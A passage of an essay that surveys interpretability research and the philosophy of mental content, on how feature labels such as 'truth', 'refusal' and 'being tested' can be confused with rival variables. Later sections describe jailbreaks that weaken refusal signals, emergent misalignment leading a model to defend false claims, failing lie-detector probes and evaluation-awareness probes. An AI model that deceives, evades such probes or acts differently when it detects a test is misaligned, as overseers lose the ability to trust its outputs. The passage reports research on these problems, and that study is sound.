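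The 79 models shared one six-layer design and differed essentially only in their random seeds. In 59 of them, Li and colleagues found at least one attention head in the first three layers that gave more than 0.2 of its attention to the main clause's auxiliary on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of these 59 models, 76% followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, and 85% of all the models that followed the rule had such a head.

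The team called these "Main Auxiliary-Detecting" heads, but that name is as ambiguous as "red". In every familiar sentence the main clause's auxiliary is also the first auxiliary, so "first-auxiliary detecting" describes what the heads do there equally well. Across 79 models, the heads' presence predicts which rule a model follows, but this correlation could hold whichever of the two auxiliaries the heads respond to.

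### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues tested what the heads do by making every head in a bracket model attend equally to all the positions available to it. If the hierarchical heads carried out the nesting rule, the models should then have followed that rule less.

The result depended on the type of head. Some hierarchical heads always gave more weight to violations. Models whose heads did this on the new strings became worse at rejecting improper nesting when the team removed the heads' attention patterns. Other heads, which the team called sign-matching, favoured violations if the string ended in one and the other positions if it did not. Removing their attention patterns made models better at rejecting improper nesting, so these heads had been suppressing the rule that their presence predicted. The team found the same difference between head types when it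 altered one head at a time, and when it replaced each head's attention with its average pattern.

Such correlations are common in other sciences. Li and colleagues give the example of red hair, which is correlated with a different response to painkillers, though dyeing it wouldn't change that response. They suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or may malfunction on new strings. They reject the idea that these heads are left over from early training, because weight decay made the heads more common. If the heads are a side effect, then on an etiological theory they are like the heart's thumping, which is not the heart's function.

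In the question-formation models, removing the predictive heads' attention patterns changed how far the models followed the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point on average. Accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect.

A quarter of the sign-matching heads also changed their behaviour on the new strings, consistently favouring violations. Every new string ends with equal counts, so its last position is not a violation, and a sign-matching head should favour positions that are not violations.

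Familiar strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets are all properly nested, so they contain no violations. Any familiar string with a violation therefore has more of one kind of bracket than the other. As a result, two descriptions of a sign-matching head fit the familiar strings equally well. The head may favour violations only when closing brackets are in the majority, or it may favour them unless opening brackets are in the majority. The descriptions differ only when the counts are equal, as they are in every new string. The heads that switched may match the second description, in which case what they compute did not change. The label "sign-matching" would then have been wrong for them from the start, for the same reason that "red" might be wrong for the red-square feature.

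Ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see what it does, also gave different results on familiar and new inputs. Evening out the attention lowered the bracket models' accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.6%, but often changed their answers to new ones substantially. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup circuits that compensate for the damage on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. If so, a researcher who disables a head and sees no change on familiar inputs could be wrong to conclude that the head does nothing.

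### Predicting whether an answer will be right

Causal evidence proved more useful in an experiment with a different aim. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a given question correctly when its wording or setting had changed. They used five tasks:

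- PriceTag, where the model has to say whether a price lies within a range
- indirect object identification, where it completes a sentence with the right one of two names
- RAVEL, a test of factual recall
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects
- UnlearnHP, a test of following instructions

Each task had two altered versions, with changes such as giving prices in lira instead of dollars or using names in another language. Accuracy fell in all ten, by 1 to 27 points.

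Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a simple description of how the model solves the task. In PriceTag, the model must work out whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one. The researchers then look for a part of the activations that carries this intermediate result. To judge the model's answer to a new question, they copy that part of the activations from the new question into runs on several old questions that the model answered correctly. If the outputs change as the description predicts, the model has probably computed the intermediate result properly, and its answer to the new question is probably right.

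The team scored each method by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten altered versions and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. With prices in lira, it scored 0.856, while the best score from the model's confidence was 0.631. A standard probe on the last word of the prompt scored 0.955 with dollars but only 0.627 with lira. With names in another language, counterfactual simulation scored 0.997 and confidence 0.767. Counterfactual simulation helped less on MMLU. The questions there share little beyond their format, so the researchers could describe only a small part of how the model answers them.

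Features with a causal role were not always good predictors. Some parts of the early layers strongly affected the output but were weak predictors of whether the answer was right, probably because the model computed them equally well for right and wrong answers.

These results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, who compared different models and asked which of two rules each had learned. Huang and colleagues compared one model across different questions and asked whether a known mechanism was still working. A part of a network can be a good sign of which rule the model learned without carrying out that rule, and a part that carries out a known procedure can be a good place to check for breakdowns.

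Counterfactual simulation wouldn't help much with the red-square feature. It requires activations from the new question, so it can't make a prediction from familiar inputs alone. It also assumes that the new question has a correct answer, and there may not be one for a red circle.

Other methods that forecast performance have similar limits. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) extracts the circuit that a network uses for each class of object in each of several image styles. Its score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different styles, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. Across 48 image models, the score's rank correlation with accuracy on unfamiliar styles was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for the best of three measures that compare activations. But the score depends on variation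 between the styles. If every style paired red with squares, a network that used colour could have circuits as stable as a network that used shape.

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, use only familiar data to predict how well a network's features will work on new classes. They trained image networks that had almost identical accuracy on familiar classes, then measured how useful the networks' features were for classes absent from training. Networks whose activations for each familiar class varied along fewer dimensions did worse on the new classes. Low dimensionality may therefore indicate that features are too specialised, which could help when choosing between networks, but it doesn't identify the variable that a specialised feature tracks.

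### What swapping activations can show

Researchers often test a claim about a feature by intervening on it. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input, replace the feature's activation with its value on another input, and check whether the output changes as the claim predicts. One might reasonably expect this to succeed where correlation fails, since it tests the feature's effect on the output.

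Suppose a researcher runs the network on a red square and inserts the feature's activation from a blue circle. The network should now respond as if the image were blue if the feature carries colour, or as if it were a circle if the feature carries shape. In either case it should put the image in the blue-circle class, because the swap replaces both the colour and the shape.

The colour and shape hypotheses predict the same result for every swap between training images. Let *U* be colour and *V* shape, and let *g* map either value to its class. When the inserted activation comes from image *s*, the colour hypothesis predicts the class *g*(*U*(*s*)) and the shape hypothesis predicts *g*(*V*(*s*)). These are equal because *U* and *V* match on every training image. Interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that turn out as predicted, must therefore be the same for both hypotheses.

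Searching for a better place to intervene would not help either. Distributed Alignment Search, the method that Huang and colleagues used, adjusts directions in activation space until swapping activations along them has the predicted effects. A search for colour and a search for shape will give the same result if they start from the same point, as with probes trained on identical labels.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which it matters which variable a neuron represents. A model translating a sentence about a doctor into Spanish has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose that in its training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, and that a neuron's activation makes the model write the masculine article "el". Switching the neuron off would show that it affects the article, but not whether it represents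 "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is choosing the gender based on the profession, which may be an unwanted bias. If it represents "male", the model is only expressing the person's gender. Lee and colleagues argue that an interpretation is useful for detecting such a bias only if it also holds outside the training distribution.

A finer intervention can sometimes show which variable the feature depends on without new images. If the researcher knows which earlier units respond to hue and which to corners, they can run the network on the red square and replace only the hue units' activations with those from a blue circle. The feature then receives roughly the input that a blue square would produce, so if it stops activating, it depends on hue.

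This works because the researcher creates a distribution shift inside the network by combining activations in a way that no training image did. As with a test on a drawing of a blue square, the result shows how the feature is disposed to respond, and that response may still be an error. The method is most useful when nobody can produce inputs that separate the candidate variables, but it depends on having labelled the earlier units correctly, and other labels may fit those units equally well.

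Joshi and colleagues suggest how to state such results without overclaiming. A successful intervention supports a claim about the change's average effect on the inputs tested. The claim that a direction represents a particular concept is stronger, and they suggest checking whether the effect carries over to other distributions and leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this mainly to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

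### Many explanations of one mechanism

Even when a researcher knows a network's response to every possible input, more than one account of its internal mechanism may fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Logic gates can compute this in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that not both are. Another is to check separately whether only the first is true and whether only the second is.

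The team used two common research strategies. The first is to find a circuit, meaning a part of the network that gives the right answers when run alone, and then work out what each neuron in it computes. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy and an average of 535.8 consistent ways to interpret each one as a set of logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The second strategy is to propose an algorithm and then look for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

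Some of these explanations differ in a way that resembles the red-square case. In one circuit, under one interpretation, an early neuron signals that the inputs are not both true, and another signals that neither is true. A later neuron receives both signals, and the labels "either signal is on" and "copy of the first signal" fit it equally well. The first two neurons can vary separately, but the labels would differ only if the second neuron were on and the first were off. No input can produce that combination, because the inputs would have to be both true and both false.

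As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions.

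These counts depend on what Méloux and colleagues accepted as an explanation. They required a circuit to reproduce the right outputs and its labels to be consistent, but did not require an explanation to account for the neurons it left out. They suggest that stricter standards of this kind might eliminate many candidates. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a different account of how a network works.

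One can also object that the networks were tiny and had far more capacity than such a simple task needs. The team's larger example, a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, is less conclusive. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, but these are parts of explanations of the whole network only if its earlier layers also contain a valid circuit. They still argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should explain why. Another reply is that several explanations can be acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network, which makes finding a single true one less pressing.

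Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about matching algorithms to networks. Researchers usually make the match through an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into new coordinates and assigns some of them to the algorithm's variables. The theorem shows that if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

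1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as digital images and texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. For each possible output, every layer has some activations that would lead to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The second condition is largely what makes such a match possible. If each input produces different activations, a flexible enough map can assign to each set of activations the value that the algorithm's variable has for that input. The third condition ensures that some activations will produce the output the algorithm requires after an intervention. Such a match could be found for "square" in a layer where the next feature depends only on hue, provided that the layer still contains information about shape.

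The second and third conditions are idealisations. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so different inputs can produce the same activations, and some language models may be unable to produce every output. But Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They used language models with random weights, which could not do the two-name task that Huang and colleagues used. They still matched these models to an algorithm for the task with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, even though the last condition did not hold either.

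The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps, as most studies do. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's ability improved, while the most complicated maps were nearly perfect from the start. Linear maps therefore seem to reveal more about the model. But this restriction assumes that networks store their variables linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. It also can't separate colour from shape in the red-square data, because both hypotheses make the same predictions there for every map.

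Another remedy is to test a map on inputs that were not used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues found a map with one set of names and tested it on another, the accuracy was low, which suggests that the map depended on details of the first set. This is a good reason to distrust a match that has not passed such a test. For the red-square feature, though, the test would have to include a red circle or a blue square.

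## Language-model features whose labels had rivals

Li and Kaufmann's team chose the two bracket rules before training any models. With language models, researchers have usually named a feature first and later noticed that another name fitted it equally well. In some of these cases, the two names applied to the same examples in the researchers' dataset but not in the model's training data.

### Othello: black discs or my discs

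In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. The lists did not include the discs' colours. The move the model rated most likely was legal 99.99% of the time.

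The team then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activations, mislabelled at least 20% of squares at every layer. The 1.7% error rate given earlier came from non-linear probes, which are small neural networks. Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

However, the model predicts moves for both players. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) therefore trained linear probes to find which discs belong to the player about to move ("mine") and which to the opponent ("yours"). The table shows each probe's highest accuracy across layers. Their figures for the original probes differ slightly from those in the earlier paper.

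| Type of probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Simple algebra explains this pattern. Black moves first, so black discs are "mine" at odd-numbered moves and "yours" at even-numbered ones. Let *m* be 1 for my discs and −1 for yours, and let *p* be 1 at odd moves and −1 at even moves. If black is 1 and white is −1, a disc's colour is *p* × *m*. No weighted sum of *p* and *m* equals their product, so a linear probe can't recover colour from activations that store *p* and *m* separately. A small network can.

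About 53% of squares are empty on average. A probe that identified every empty square and assigned disc colours at random would be about 0.53 + 0.47/2 = 76% accurate, which is close to the accuracy of the linear colour probes.

Like "green" and "grue", each label can be defined using the other, here together with whether the move number is odd or even. But "mine" is much easier to read from the activations.

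The two labels were indistinguishable on black's turns alone. But whole games include both players' turns, so the labels differed at every second move in both the model's training data and the probes' data. Researchers could have told them apart from the start if anyone had tried the second label.

Nanda and colleagues also changed the owner of a disc by pushing the activations along the "mine" or "yours" direction. Over 1,000 positions, the model then averaged 0.10 errors in predicting which moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the push and 0.12 with the earlier non-linear method. These scores fit both labels equally well, because turning a black disc white also changes whose disc it is. The better evidence for "mine" is that the same direction works at every move. It turns white discs black at odd moves and black discs white at even ones, so it can't be a direction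 for black.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that legal moves in Othello depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move. If every disc changed colour and the other player were about to move, the same moves would be legal. So "mine" is also the variable that the later layers need, which matters on Millikan's theory. Some attention heads take information only from the player's own moves, and others only from the opponent's.

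Non-linear probes could recover "black", so the label correctly described information in the activations, but it was the wrong name for the directions the model uses. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They imagine a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call it a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared, which appears in Newton's law of gravity.

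The label "mine" could mean "belongs to the player about to move" or "black at odd moves, white at even moves". The labels for the probes followed the second rule, treating black discs as "mine" at every odd move and white discs as "mine" at every even one. But an Othello player who has no legal move must pass, and after one pass black moves at the even numbers, so the two meanings give opposite answers for every disc. The average accuracies don't show which of these the model tracks. The probes become less accurate late in the game, when passes are most common, but Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may then find legal moves without working out the whole board.

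### Truth, likely text and common belief

If a language model had a feature for truth, that feature could help reveal when the model's output contradicts what the model represents as true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to find such a feature, using true and false statements on several subjects. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b. The rebuilt probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, a subject left out of their training. Their accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing, on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

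A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, so these probes partly ignored it. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to their training data raised the score only to between 53% and 60%. "Truth" was therefore the wrong label for what they had found. Their training statements contained few negations, so a variable such as "these words belong together" fitted almost as well as truth. Ordinary text is full of negations, so the two variables coincided in the researchers' data but not in the model's training data.

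In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested a more specific rival explanation, that such probes detect text to which the model assigns a high probability. They measured how the truth of a statement correlates with the probability that LLaMA-2 models assign to it.

| Statements | Correlation between truth and log probability |
|---|---|
| A city is in a country | 0.85 |
| A city is not in a country | −0.63 |
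| A Spanish word means an English word | 0.95 |
| A Spanish word does not mean an English word | −0.89 |

Truth and likelihood are negatively correlated for negated statements. For example, "France" is the most probable country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", but it makes the statement false. Negated statements can therefore help distinguish a feature that represents truth from one that represents likelihood.

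They also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. These probes classified the Spanish translations accurately but did worse than chance on statements where truth and likelihood are negatively correlated. Probes trained on number comparisons, with both "larger than" and "smaller than", scored over 95% on the translations in the two larger models. Likelihood alone can't explain the truth probes' results.

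The best label also depends on the layer. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities differ in one direction, and their negations differ in the opposite direction. In later layers, the two directions become perpendicular and eventually align. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like a close association between words, such as "Paris" and "France", and that later layers represent something more abstract.

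Marks and Tegmark then added each probe's direction to the activations for false statements and subtracted it for true ones. An effect of 0 means the model's verdict did not change, and 1 means the model classified false statements as true as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction from statements about cities and their negations had effects of 0.85 on false statements and 0.97 on true ones. A direction from the likely and unlikely text also had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. They ran this test on the Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95, and they suggest this may be why the likelihood direction did so well. When two possible labels are this strongly correlated in the test data, even a large causal effect is weak evidence for one over the other.

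Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that none of this separates "true" from "commonly believed". Levinstein and Herrmann explain that the problem is hard to avoid because researchers can only label statements whose truth they know, and most of those are also widely believed, easy to verify and accepted by scientists. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would have scored well on all the original datasets.

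Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, has the same problem. It looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1 and are far from 0.5. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is not both, also equals 1, so consistency can't single out truth. In their tests, the method was right only 50% to 57% of the time, often because it had found a direction for the word "not".

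Truth and common belief are hard to separate in a model's training data too, because people mostly write what they believe. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show one way training could produce a truth direction. They trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements occur with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false, which helped it predict the rest of the text. But careful writers share some mistakes, and those mistakes occur alongside true statements. The same process could therefore produce a direction for "what careful writers believe", which would group those mistakes with true statements.

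In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) separated truth from what people believed in the past. For each of 15 historical characters, they collected false statements that the character would have accepted and others on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted the false statement that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They trained one probe to tell these two groups apart and another to tell true statements from false ones. The two probes' directions were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.003.

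The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play each character. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, falsehoods the character believed scored 0.43, and statements that were true both then and now scored 0.86. Fine-tuning had raised the score of the believed falsehoods by only 0.05. Other falsehoods on the same topics scored similarly, so the topics or wording probably explain more of the 0.43 than past belief does.

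This is good evidence against "believed at the time" as the label for the truth direction, but the direction is not completely independent of the character. For all 15 characters, when the model played the character, the scores of falsehoods the character believed fell less than the scores of other falsehoods. "Commonly believed today" also remains a candidate, because few people still believe in the aether. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of what the model believes.

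Another of their experiments suggests a further candidate label, "what the model will stand by". Training a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on many other subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In a Llama model trained this way, the scores of false statements that denied atrocities or praised their perpetrators rose by 0.28 on the same scale. The model also defended 56% of false claims when challenged. The direction now misrepresents some of these statements if it represents truth, but the higher scores may be correct if it represents what the model will stand by. In the models fine-tuned to play characters, a statement's score only weakly predicted whether the model would defend it (a correlation of 0.21).

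Lie-detection probes have also done poorly on unfamiliar cases. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 responses from models playing characters such as conspiracy theorists. Many failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character, so the instruction to play that character gave no clue. In *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), which used 13 models trained to say things they did not believe, scores fell sharply for every detector based on activations or output probabilities. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

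### Harmful requests and refusals

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have found a direction in activation space that controls refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined the common assumption that this direction also represents harmfulness. Both labels fit typical examples, since models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones. Harmfulness and refusal also nearly coincide in safety training, because developers reward that pattern. But the much larger body of text used in earlier training includes harmful material without refusals, so a model could learn to represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

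The labels "harm" and "refusal" differ when a model mistakenly refuses a harmless request or accepts a harmful one. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations for such requests at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, accepted harmful requests resembled other harmful requests, so the activations seemed to be grouped by harm. The chat format adds fixed markers after the instruction. At the last marker, accepted harmful requests resembled accepted harmless ones, so the grouping there seemed to follow refusal. Removing the markers made models much less likely to refuse.

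This doesn't yet prove that the activations after the markers represent refusal. They might still represent harmfulness, and the model might accept a harmful request because it misjudges the request as harmless. The team raises this objection in a blog post about the paper and answers it with a causal test.

Zhao and colleagues took one direction from each of two points in the prompt. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so they could not tell from refusals alone what each direction represents. They therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the answer. The table gives the examples in their slides.

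| Request | Normal answer | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The bomb example tests the refusal direction better than the cake example does. If that direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" even more likely, but the answer changed to "No". In the cake example, the answer was already "No", so it would have stayed the same even if adding the direction had no effect.

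"Harmful" was therefore the wrong label for the refusal direction. But "refusal" may not be quite right either, because a "No" in this test means that the request is harmless, so it isn't a refusal. Zhao and colleagues describe the direction as one that triggers words with the meaning of refusal, but "negative reply" fits their examples at least as well.

When a chatbot refuses to explain how to bake a cake, the label given to the direction affects where one looks for the error. If the direction represents harm, it has misrepresented the request. If it represents refusal, it correctly indicates what the model is about to do, and the error lies in how the model reached that decision. Zhao and colleagues found that models often refused requests that the harmfulness direction classified as harmless.

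Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, reduced the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal strong. On Qwen2, a detector based on the model's representation of harmfulness correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to catch unsafe requests. *HARC* (2026) also reports that models encode harmfulness and refusal as separable directions.

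The label "harmful" may itself be too broad, because the harmfulness direction may combine several narrower variables. It differs somewhat between categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent.

### Being tested or looking like a test

Safety researchers look for a direction that represents being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained a probe for this and checked it on a different dataset. The probe ranked a random test prompt above a random ordinary one with probability 0.816. On the same measure, prompt length alone scored 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. The paper concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness, but these comparisons ruled out only two simple rival explanations.

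Format is another rival, since test questions are often multiple-choice. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied the format and purpose of prompts separately. She trained one probe only on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, as in earlier work, and another on all four combinations of format and purpose. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test, based on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

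| Type of prompt | Probe trained on two types | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Ordinary user request | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User request rewritten as a benchmark question | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Conversational text from a test dataset | 0.0% | 100.0% |

This is the same arrangement as the red squares and blue circles, except that the missing combinations were available. The first probe followed format almost perfectly, so "being tested" was the wrong label for it. Prompt length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two kinds of prompt used to train the probe. Formal language doesn't explain it either, because the probe classified almost none of the user requests as tests after they were rewritten in an academic tone.

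The second probe's success shows that the activations contain information separating the two groups regardless of format, so the candidates coincided only in the earlier researchers' data. But that information may not be about being tested, because all the non-test prompts came from ShareGPT, a single collection of user conversations. "Did not come from ShareGPT" would fit the second probe's labels equally well. The probe also classified every conversational test prompt as a test, even though these prompts were opening lines of dialogues, which give little sign of being part of a test.

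Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections for testing model safety. Neither probe classified any of the prompts as tests. The second probe therefore doesn't detect evaluations in general, though the model may still represent them in a way this probe missed.

What a feature represents may also depend on the size of the model. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that evaluation awareness depends less on format and more on context as models grow. Marks and Tegmark likewise found more abstract truth directions in larger models.

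In another published case, Abdelnabi and Salem trained a probe on the activations of Qwen3-32B, averaged over sentences in which the model seemed to recognise a test, and reported 95.1% accuracy. *PRISM* (2026) describes a classifier whose only input was which words each of those sentences contained. It scored 96.5%, relying most on "test", "hypothetical" and "testing". The probe's accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer the label "the model recognises a test" to "the sentence mentions a test". Abdelnabi and Salem also found that pushing activations along the probe's direction changed how often the model complied with requests. That result doesn't depend on the probe's accuracy, but a direction that represents talk about tests might have the same effect.

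## Accepting more than one content

In each of these cases, researchers looked for the single label that fitted best. Some philosophers doubt that every state has a single content. One view is that a state can have several contents at once. Another is that it has a content only relative to what somebody wants to explain. A third proposal is to judge a label only by its predictions, and a fourth is to build one content out of all the candidates.

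### Several contents at once

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, defends indeterminacy realism, the view that some representations have more than one content. His main evidence is the long dispute about the frog. Neander and Millikan disagree about both which theory is right and which answer a good theory should give. Bergman thinks the best explanation of this disagreement is that no single answer is correct.

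Disagreement about what a state represents is weak evidence that it has more than one content, since people without a magnet could also have argued for years about which iron filing was magnetised. Bergman supported his view by comparing the frog's state with vague words such as "tall", but he has since concluded that vagueness is probably different. If the contents of "tall" were "at least 179.9 cm", "at least 180.0 cm" and so on, the list would need a definite beginning and end, and "tall" has no sharp limits.

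His later paper, *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, makes a better argument, based on three things that people expect of a content. It should set a norm, so that the state can be wrong; the state should indicate it, which means making it more probable; and it should make sense of the behaviour that the state produces. Bergman argues that several contents can each meet all three expectations. When a frog snaps at an insect, the event resembles its ancestors' successes in two respects, because the target is both a small, dark, moving thing and an insect. When it snaps at a pellet, only the first resemblance holds, so the state is correct in one respect and incorrect in the other.

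Some contents do one of these jobs better than others, and Bergman suggests using measures from Martínez to record the differences. For example, the mechanism that makes Democritus eat orange, round things indicates "orange and round" with certainty but "peach" with a probability of only 0.9. But a correct response adds 10 units of fitness on average if the content is "peach" and 8.8 if it is "orange and round", so "peach" explains his eating better. Someone who studies his senses could therefore have good reason to prefer "orange and round", while someone who studies his diet could have good reason to prefer "peach".

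Bergman doesn't apply this to every state. People generally agree on what a belief is about, so a theory that gave most beliefs several contents would be hard to defend. He argues that states used in inference can have a single content even if simpler ones do not. A feature in a small classifier resembles the frog's state, while some features in a language model may be more like beliefs.

### The red-square feature with two contents

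Suppose, for simplicity, that the red-square feature has the indeterminacy profile {red, square}. The broad version of teleosemantics that Bergman uses would also allow "red and square" and "red or square", because both were true whenever the feature fired usefully in training.

| Response | By the norm "red" | By the norm "square" |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on a red square | correct | correct |
| Fires on a blue circle | error | error |
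| Fires on a red circle | correct | error |
| Fires on a blue square | error | correct |

If the feature does not fire, the result in every row is reversed. The feature can therefore still misrepresent its input outright, by firing on a blue circle or failing to fire on a red square. But the claim that it fires on red circles by mistake is incomplete unless we also say which norm it breaks.

If a feature has more than one content, it also has more than one error rate. Suppose a test contains 40 red squares, 40 blue circles, 10 red circles and 10 blue squares, and the feature fires on every red image and on two of the blue circles. Its error rate is 2% by the norm "red" and 22% by the norm "square". A researcher can report both figures, or say that 2% of the responses are wrong by both norms.

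No response to a red circle satisfies both norms, because firing breaks the norm for squares and not firing breaks the norm for red things. Bergman's own norms are more lenient, since they limit when a state may occur but never require it to occur. By those norms, a feature that fired only on red squares would never be wrong.

Bergman expects the contents in a profile to complement each other, as "insect" and "small, dark, moving thing" do in the frog's habitat. The contents of the red-square feature do so only during training. If half the training images are red squares and the rest are neither red nor square, firing raises the probability of red and of square from ½ to 1. If all four combinations of hue and shape then become equally common and the feature responds only to hue, firing still makes red certain, but the probability of square stays at ½. "Square" remains in the profile because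 of the feature's history, although the feature no longer indicates it.

### Truth and grue-like contents

Many philosophers hold that a representation is correct if and only if it is true, and that truth doesn't come in respects or degrees. If so, a state can't be correct by one norm and incorrect by another. Bergman replies that correctness and truth may be different. Some philosophers think that only language-like representations can be true or false, though other representations can be correct or incorrect. Truth may also belong to contents rather than to the states that carry them. If a state responding to a red circle has the contents "this is red" and "this is square", the first content is true and the second is false, so no single thing is both. Bergman admits that this leaves something to explain, because people normally use a sentence to pick out the one thing they are calling true.

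A more technical worry is that a profile might include contents like "grue". Past frogs succeeded by catching insects before some future time *t*. Those successes also fit a pattern in which frogs catch insects before *t* and pellets afterwards, when a researcher rewards them with food for catching pellets. The frog's state would then also represent "insect before *t* or pellet after *t*", along with endlessly many similar contents.

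Bergman excludes grue-like contents by counting only natural resemblances to past successes. He doesn't analyse what makes a resemblance natural, because other areas of philosophy need the same distinction and he thinks a theory of content may borrow it. Like Lewis's appeal to natural properties, this restriction would remove grue-like contents from the feature's profile and leave "red" and "square". It wouldn't remove the pattern of light on the frog's retina, which almost nobody accepts as a content. Bergman leaves open whether to accept that content or narrow the theory.

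### Contents that depend on the investigator

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan holds that vehicles are real physical states but that their contents depend partly on people's purposes. She treats a content as a gloss, an informal description that connects a mechanism with the ability someone wants to explain. A scientist who studies the frog's place in its environment will probably say that a state in the frog represents a fly, while one who studies its visual system may say that the same state represents a small, dark, moving thing.

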